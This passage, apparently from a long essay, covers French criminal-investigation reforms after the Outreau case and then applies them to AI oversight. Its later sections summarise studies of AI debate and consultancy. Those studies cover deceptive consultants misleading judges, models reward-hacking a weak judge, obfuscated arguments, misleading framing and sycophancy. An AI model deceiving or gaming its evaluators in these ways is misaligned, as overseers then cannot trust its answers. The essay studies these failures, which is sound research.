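which is worse than with one judge alone. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse here, because each judge is more likely to overlook the check than to think of it. A panel therefore helps a search only if a single member can insist on an inquiry. If the coordinating judge did most of the investigating and the others joined in for the main decisions, they would have been little more than second readers.

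France never tried the panels, so how well they would have worked is unknown. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, they were postponed three times because of their cost, the last time to January 2015. Judges had already been concentrated in fewer places, and the same question describes the effect on the Ardennes. The department used to have three posts for investigating judges, but after the 2007 law all its serious criminal cases went to Reims.

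In July 2013 the government introduced a looser version, *Projet de loi relatif à la collégialité de l'instruction* (2013), under which panels would no longer be automatic. In the reply to Léonard (2014), the minister announced another delay to give Parliament time to vote on the bill. In May 2016 deputies instead adopted a repeal that Raimbourg, Le Bouillonnec and Clément (2016) proposed in *Amendement n° 392*. That July they rejected *Amendement n° 133*, in which Dolez, Asensi and colleagues (2016) tried to save the panels. The wider reform became law in November as *LOI no 2016-1547 du 18 novembre 2016*.

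Other parts of the 2007 law did take effect. A person accused by several people can now ask to confront each accuser separately, and the judge may not refuse just because a group confrontation is planned. Sandrine Lavier had asked for separate confrontations. Judges must also record their interviews with people under investigation for serious crimes, and an order sending someone to trial must set out the evidence for and against them.

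Separate confrontations may be the most useful of these changes for catching a false story. If Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque had each described Legrand's shop alone, their descriptions of an invented shop would probably have differed. But this depends on the judge asking for such details, and the judge can still refuse a request for separate confrontations for other reasons.

The law also let the parties or the prosecutor request a public hearing at which the investigation chamber reviews the whole inquiry. In the reply to Morel-A-L'Huissier (2010), the justice minister argued that such measures had largely met the law's aims even without the panels. That assessment is generous because, although a public hearing gives the defence a better chance to persuade the appeal judges, nobody at the hearing has gone to look for new evidence.

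### Abolition proposed, and the position in 2026

In January 2009, while the panels were on hold, President Nicolas Sarkozy announced that he wanted to abolish the investigating judge instead. That September, a committee led by Philippe Léger, a former senior magistrate, recommended doing so. Prosecutors would run all investigations. A "judge of the investigation and liberties" would authorise detention and other intrusive measures, and could order an inquiry that the prosecutor had refused. The committee left prosecutors under the minister's authority, the problem Houillon had raised three years earlier. Many magistrates and lawyers objected, and the government dropped the plan.

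At Boulogne, the Léger design would have put Gérald Lesigne, who already believed in the Belgian connection, in charge of the inquiry. Legrand's only protection would have been a judge willing to overrule Lesigne at the defence's request. That would have been better than asking Burgaud to overrule himself, but the judge would have known the case only from Lesigne's file.

France still had investigating judges in 2026. *Amendement n° CL22*, by Balage El Mariky, Amirshahi and colleagues, describes the investigating judge as an independent magistrate who looks for evidence on both sides, much as the law did before Outreau. The amendment sought to prevent prosecutors from initiating guilty pleas under a plan to allow such pleas for serious crimes. The government withdrew the plan in June, and franceinfo's *Retrait du "plaider-coupable" criminel du projet de réforme de la justice* (2026) reports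 that the head of the association of French bar leaders called this a victory. When a defendant pleads guilty, the accusers may not have to repeat their story in open court, where the Outreau accusations were discredited.

The rest of that bill, *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), was mostly about delays and went back to the Senate on 7 July. One article gave more decisions to the president of the investigation chamber sitting alone, the opposite of what Houillon had wanted. *Amendement n° 386* opposed this on the ground that a panel protects its members, because nobody can attribute the decision to one of them. Guy Canivet had complained to the Outreau commission about this dilution of responsibility. A panel only spreads the blame unless a member who has doubts can act on them.

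### Countries that gave the inquiry to prosecutors

Germany abolished its investigating judge in 1975, and Italy did so in the code that took effect in 1989. Switzerland followed in 2011, when a single federal code replaced the cantons' own codes. Spain's government proposed the same change in 2025.

Countries that dropped the investigating judge do not seem to have done so mainly for accuracy. Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage told the French deputies that some countries saw the investigating judge as a symbol of authoritarian justice. In established democracies, she thought, the need for simpler and faster procedures mattered more. Prosecutors had taken over the simple cases first, and then it seemed pointless to keep a separate official for the rest. The drafters of the Napoleonic code had feared letting prosecutors investigate. One of them, Cambacérès, said that such a prosecutor would be "a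 little tyrant".

A judge usually balances the prosecutor's power. In Germany this judge, the *Ermittlungsrichter*, must approve detention, searches and telephone taps, and may question the suspect in person. The judge has not run the inquiry, so has no theory to defend. But the French liaison magistrate in Germany reported that this judge sees each case occasionally, often in a hurry, and tends to check only whether a request is legal. The magistrate thought the judge's main effect was to make prosecutors take more care over their requests, because they expect someone to look at them. The German appeal courts examine detentions much more closely.

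In Legrand's case, the *Ermittlungsrichter* would have been another reader of the prosecutor's file. A careful appeal court might have noticed that the file contained no proof of the shop and released him sooner, but nobody would have discovered that the story was false.

Italy went further and gave the parties control of the evidence. After fifteen years, liaison magistrates told the deputies that the shortcuts meant to keep cases out of court had not reduced the courts' workload enough, and that the code had lost its coherence through constant amendment. These findings concern workload and drafting rather than wrongful verdicts. Houillon wrote that nobody had been able to prove that party-led procedure was by nature less prone to error, and Italy's later record of wrongful convictions and unjust detentions does not prove it. Even counting false convictions before and after a reform would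 be weak evidence, because they can take decades to come to light.

### Slobogin's three borrowings

While continental Europe borrowed from the common law, the American law professor Christopher Slobogin argued for borrowing in the other direction. His article *Lessons From Inquisitorialism* (2014) blames American party-led procedure for wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and wrongful sentences, and proposes three changes as a package. Slobogin (2025) repeats the proposals in a book. O'Donnell, in *What Can the American Justice System Learn from European Courts*, describes how they would work:

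- The judge has more say in choosing witnesses and questions them first, using a case file that contains everything collected before trial. The parties ask their questions afterwards.
- The court takes a larger part in choosing experts, both the judge and the parties examine them, and nobody may coach them.
- Defendants tell their story in their own words without taking an oath. Slobogin would also like to stop prosecutors from using earlier convictions to discredit them.

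The article calls the defendant's testimony "required", while O'Donnell writes that courts would encourage it. The difference matters because the American constitution protects the right to refuse to testify.

However, the assize court at Saint-Omer already had close equivalents of all three changes. The presiding judge had read the file and led the questioning, a judge had chosen the psychologists, and the defendants spoke at length. The court acquitted Legrand but convicted six other innocent people. The three changes don't affect the investigation, so they wouldn't have sent anyone to Ostend.

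This is a little unfair to Slobogin, whose proposals are for a country where the defence can already investigate for itself. An American lawyer could have consulted the register without asking anyone. Where the defence has that freedom, a defendant's own account may be valuable as a second coherent story. Neutral experts would have less reason to favour a side, but they would have official standing, as the Outreau psychologists did, and the defence in that case had no way to get a second opinion. Using neutral experts is safe only if each party can still call its own.

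The judge's new role is the least convincing of the three. Slobogin believes it would bring out more facts and more accurate ones, but Block and Parker's experiment supports this only for facts that the opponent has no hint of. The judge would also read the investigators' file before the trial, which risks confirmation bias.

### Findley's shared investigation

Keith Findley, an American law professor who has worked to free innocent prisoners, agrees that his country's trials are poor at finding the truth, but he does not think judges can replace advocates. He cites research on people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In 32 per cent of their cases, the courts found an error at trial but upheld the conviction. They called the error "harmless", which usually means they thought the person was guilty.

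Findley does not accuse these judges of bad faith. Most defendants before them are guilty, so a judge who assumes that the next one is guilty will usually be right. The judge therefore has little reason to spend a week on the remote chance that this defendant is innocent, whereas a defence lawyer has reason to do so in every case.

He would instead keep the opposing lawyers but make them share one investigation. A defendant could choose trial under the existing system or send the case to a new Office of Public Advocacy, whose lawyers would take turns prosecuting and defending. In each case a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would jointly supervise the police and the forensic laboratory, and either could ask for further inquiries. They would interview witnesses together, which makes coaching harder, and share all the evidence. The defendant would keep the right to silence and to confidential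 talks with the defence lawyer, but would have to accept that both lawyers work for the same office.

Parts of this design already exist in Switzerland where, according to Findley, defence lawyers can attend interviews before trial and ask the police to investigate further. The Swiss criminologist Martin Killias says that police there often work hard to rule out other suspects because they expect such requests.

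This design and Delmas-Marty's would have given Legrand the best chance. His lawyer could have had the police check the register, and the officer's report would have gone straight into evidence. The lawyer could also have asked for Legrand's working hours and bank records.

The design still depends on a lawyer thinking to ask for an inquiry, and the defence at Outreau was uneven. Its safeguards against abuse could also discourage honest requests. Findley expects defence lawyers to avoid pointless inquiries because they will not want to annoy colleagues and because the prosecution will see the results. But an innocent man whose alibi witness may have confused the day also has reason to fear what the prosecution will see, and his lawyer may also worry about annoying colleagues. Letting either side order an inquiry, with a judge to stop abuses, would keep most of the benefit without putting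 both lawyers in one office.

### Schünemann's judge without a file

Schünemann and Bandilla would separate investigating from judging at the trial itself by using an active judge who has not read the case file. They found this arrangement in neither Germany nor the United States. Investigators would form the hypothesis, and the judge would test it by asking questions.

Such a judge might do well with the story about Legrand. Someone who had read two years of accusations might assume the shop in Ostend existed and ask what went on there. A judge hearing of it for the first time would be more likely to ask how anybody knew it existed. But only someone who had checked the register could have answered, and the judge would not have known before the hearing that anyone needed to check it. By the time of the trial, Legrand had also been in prison for more than two years.

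Damaška objects that a judge who does not know the case asks worse questions. One possible answer is to have one judge read the file and lead the questioning, and have others who have not read it decide. The French assize court is close to this, except that the presiding judge also deliberates and votes with the jurors.

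## AI oversight by debate or by a questioning judge

Schünemann and Bandilla recommend that judges come to trial without having read the file. Such a judge knows less than everyone who addresses the court. People who oversee advanced AI systems are increasingly in the same position, though not by choice. They have to decide whether an AI system's answer is true when the system has more information than they do. They often cannot check the answer themselves, and a false one may come with a coherent explanation.

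Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. One proposed solution is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that may be false, and the judge can ask questions. In a judge-led design, the judge chooses the questions, the evidence and the tests, much as an investigating judge does.

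### Debaters who had read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first paper to compare AI debate with litigation at length. In its main experiment, people stood in for future AI systems. The 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the judge did the same with a single expert, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

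Judges reached the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the study, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

The judges' scores suggest a larger gap. Each judge scored

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

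so someone who gave even odds and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The average judge of a consultancy would therefore have done better to give even odds, despite being right three times in four. The formula punishes confident mistakes heavily: a judge who is 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3. Judges tended to be overconfident in consultancies, which is what Pennington and Hastie's story model would predict, since people trust a story more when nobody offers a second one.

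The researchers also examined the wrong verdicts. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failure to deceive people in 2023 is no reason to expect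 the same of current systems.

### Why consultancy is not inquisitorial procedure

The difference between 84 and 74 per cent does not show that party-led trials work better than judge-led ones. The experimenters assigned the consultant a side to argue, whether or not it was true. The judge could question the consultant but could not read the story, hear anyone else or order a test. A closer legal equivalent would be a hearing where only the prosecution appears and half of all prosecutions are false.

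The debates were not purely adversarial either, because the judge asked questions in them too. The experiment therefore measured how much an opponent adds when the judge is already asking questions. That is useful to know, especially because the judges in the tavern-brawl experiment only listened. A fairer test of inquisitorial procedure would let the judge search the story and choose a few passages, then compare the verdicts with those based on passages that two debaters picked.

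Assigning the consultant a side may also make consultancy look worse than it needs to be. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that an overseer can let even a potentially deceptive AI choose which answer to defend, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

### When an opponent helps

In 2024 Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-text test with AI systems as debaters and weaker ones as judges. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time after hearing debaters trained to be persuasive, compared with 54 per cent without a debate. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

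A Google DeepMind team then extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains. When the judge could already see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So part of the early success probably came from debaters bringing out passages that the judge had not seen. That is an advantage in a trial, where facts are often hidden, but these results don't show that debate helps a judge interpret evidence everyone can already see.

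Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this second problem with programming tasks and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker judge saw the task, the solution and the arguments. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

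In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. The judges had therefore become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A court that merely became more reluctant to convict would also acquit more guilty people.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two failed pairings, judges checked much less themselves after a critic had commented, and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the custody judges in the Outreau case seem to have become less careful in a similar way once somebody else had examined the evidence.

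A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. In preliminary runs with one model, letting the judge ask questions also had no significant effect on accuracy. Those runs are too limited to rule out a benefit from judicial questioning, but they don't support the idea that questions alone would make up for a judge's weakness.

### Judges who start with a false belief

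A false story is hardest to correct when the judge already believes it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about a little-known scientific or technical development. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false claim that American policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research on them, because the claim fits that belief.

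Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of human judges from 41 to 58 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. The debate group happened to start below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been a return towards chance. Even so, the result is in the same direction as that of the tavern-brawl experiment for judges who expected guilt.

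Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13 per cent before the debate and 8 per cent after it. It seems to have treated the debate as further support for that belief. Debate may therefore help a person reject a false story but strengthen an AI judge's belief in one.

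### Rewarding the winner

Developers also want to use debate in training, where the judge's verdict serves as a reward and the model learns to produce more of whatever wins. A model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. With no opponent, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers became less accurate. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy held up.

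The best accuracy reached 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without. A model whose rewards came from the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. But the researchers had to restrict the critic. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this, at the cost of some explanations that might have helped the judge. Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination contains the same danger, since an opponent who is paid to discredit a witness gains from discrediting an honest one too.

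Mathematics is also a favourable test, because a wrong answer contains an error that a critic can point to. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates between people in which a dishonest debater could build an argument so long that neither side could confidently say where it went wrong, though both knew it did. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical protocol, prover-estimator debate, to reduce the risk from such obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before they could rely on debate, along with good human input and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

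An AI can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence affects how people interpret it, so a judge may verify the right statement and still accept an interpretation that the AI chose strategically. In the Jensen trial, a lawyer for either side could have quoted Julie Jensen's letter accurately. The jury could not have learned from checking the quotation whether she feared her husband or wanted to frame him.

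### Judges who investigate

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an investigating judge. In its first study, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking freely with GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them did not improve people's results overall, but it helped when GPT-4 was wrong.

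In the second study, people read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. GPT-4 also gave one group guidance on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. Like Rassin's Dutch judges, they could choose what to look for, but this did not stop them from being misled by the answer they had read first.

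The researchers also re-examined data from an earlier experiment in which people had reported that cross-examining the model helped them. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because people talk longer about harder questions, not because the questioning did harm, but the data do not show that it helped.

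An AI judge can also investigate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) describes systems that use search engines, run computer code and retrieve documents before reaching a verdict. Another paper titled *Agent-as-a-Judge* (November 2026) says that such a judge must do at least one real check, and that the more flexible systems revise what to inspect and when to stop as evidence comes in. This kind of judging is far closer to inquisitorial procedure than consultancy is. It suits software particularly well because the judge can run a program instead of relying on someone's account of what it does.

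In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can safely lead such an inquiry. The AI makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. However good the AI's explanation sounds, the person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails.

Suppose that each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, whatever the AI answers and even allowing for the person's slips. Suppose too that a true claim survives each check 98 per cent of the time, because the AI sometimes answers badly and the person sometimes errs. The results after five and ten checks are

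| Checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% | at least 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% |
| 10 | at most 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% | at least 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% |

More checks catch more false claims but reject more true ones, and in practice a tired person will also make more slips.

The proof requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, which is a difficult condition to meet. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference timetable. If the timetable contains a clash, it fails at least one of its requirements, and a check chosen at random has a known chance of finding the failure. A story about a crime has no such list of requirements. If a false story fits everything in the case file, it will pass every check drawn from the file. The proof therefore covers claims that someone can break into testable parts, but the hard part of exposing a false story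 is thinking of a test that is not already in the file.

### Can an AI be a neutral magistrate?

Michael and colleagues recognise that party-led trials have serious faults, such as unequal resources and lawyers who distort the facts. They think AI debate can avoid some of these, since the same model can argue both sides and long debates cost little to run. They also consider the inquisitorial alternative, a neutral magistrate with no interest except the truth, and give a reason for not building one. To reward an AI magistrate for finding the truth, developers would have to recognise the truth when it was found, and the difficulty is that they can't. Debate is less demanding for developers, because they only have to reward whichever side persuades the judge.

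The argument is strong against a powerful AI investigator that works alone. A human judge has no stake in the verdict because the state pays the same salary either way. But an AI has a stake in what its evaluator believes if its training rewards depend on the evaluator's approval. Telling it to be neutral may not be enough. One of Kenton and colleagues' prompts told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the critic still got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. In other runs, rewards overrode prompts that told the model to misbehave, so they can presumably override instructions to be neutral too.

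But debate needs a truthful judge too. If that judge is an AI, the same question arises about the rewards used to train it. Advocates of debate can fairly answer that the judge may be a person or a weaker, better understood model, and has the easier job of comparing two arguments. Debate therefore requires less trust than an AI magistrate does, but it still requires some.

The objection also assumes that the investigator must be the powerful AI. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a person directs the inquiry and does not need to trust the AI, because only passed checks count. The objection therefore does not apply where suitable checks exist. A researcher interviewed by Robert Wiblin suggests another approach, which is to build predictors that have no goals and use them to estimate the probability that an action proposed by an untrusted AI would cause harm. Such a predictor would have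 no reason to favour a side. However, its developers would still have to show that it had no hidden goals and that its predictions were accurate in cases nobody could check, so part of the original problem would remain.

The judge could also keep control of the inquiry while AI systems with opposing incentives do the searching. Each side would propose tests that might expose weaknesses in the other's case, and the judge would decide which to run. Only the judge would have to be neutral. Legal reformers have proposed a similar separation of roles, but this approach needs to be compared directly with ordinary debate.

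### Where the legal parallels hold and where they fail

Several failures in the legal record resemble known weaknesses of AI systems, but these are analogies, and none of the AI experiments tested them against real trials.

According to the Belgian police, Myriam Badaoui agreed with whatever investigators suggested. A sycophantic model similarly gives users the answers they seem to want, which can result from training on human approval. In both cases, a judge who asks leading questions hears his own theory repeated and may take it for confirmation. An opponent helps because one side always gains from contradicting the judge.

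However, an investigator had only one Badaoui to question, and each interview could affect the next. An overseer can ask many fresh copies of a model the same question, worded to suggest a different answer each time. If the copies give whichever answer the wording suggests, their answers are worthless as evidence. The younger Daniel Legrand ran a test of this kind when he invented a murder, but he could run it only once.

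A debate between two copies of one model is like the case at Outreau, where the magistrates all read the same file. If the model lacks a fact or has learned a falsehood, neither copy is likely to correct the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. That helps the judge if the belief is true, but if both copies share a false belief, the one defending it has the advantage.

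Panels of judges have the same weakness. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three copies of one model in the roles of sceptic, advocate and expert, all with the same evidence. The sceptic has a veto, but it applies only after a check for a majority, so it cannot block a claim that the other two accept. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time, so discussion tended to spread the right answer.

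The comparison with Outreau is partly unfair to debate, because the magistrates had no reason to disagree with one another, whereas developers can reward one copy of a model for finding the other's mistakes. The mathematics experiment shows that a copy can find mistakes that are visible in the argument, even though both copies have the same knowledge. When exposing a mistake takes a fact that neither copy has, using different models or letting the critic search for new evidence should help more than another round of argument.

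The last parallel is that an AI investigator, like a human one, might settle on the first suspect who fits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and in research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts.

The causes may be different, though. The Swedish judges who had ordered a detention had their own decision to defend. A model that stops after its first attempt may simply not have searched further, and Epoch AI's tasks did not involve accusing anyone. An overseer can also easily replace an AI investigator by giving the raw evidence to a new one that has not seen the first one's theory. But a second copy of the same model may well make the same first attempt, so the replacement should be a different model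 or have to start from a rival account.
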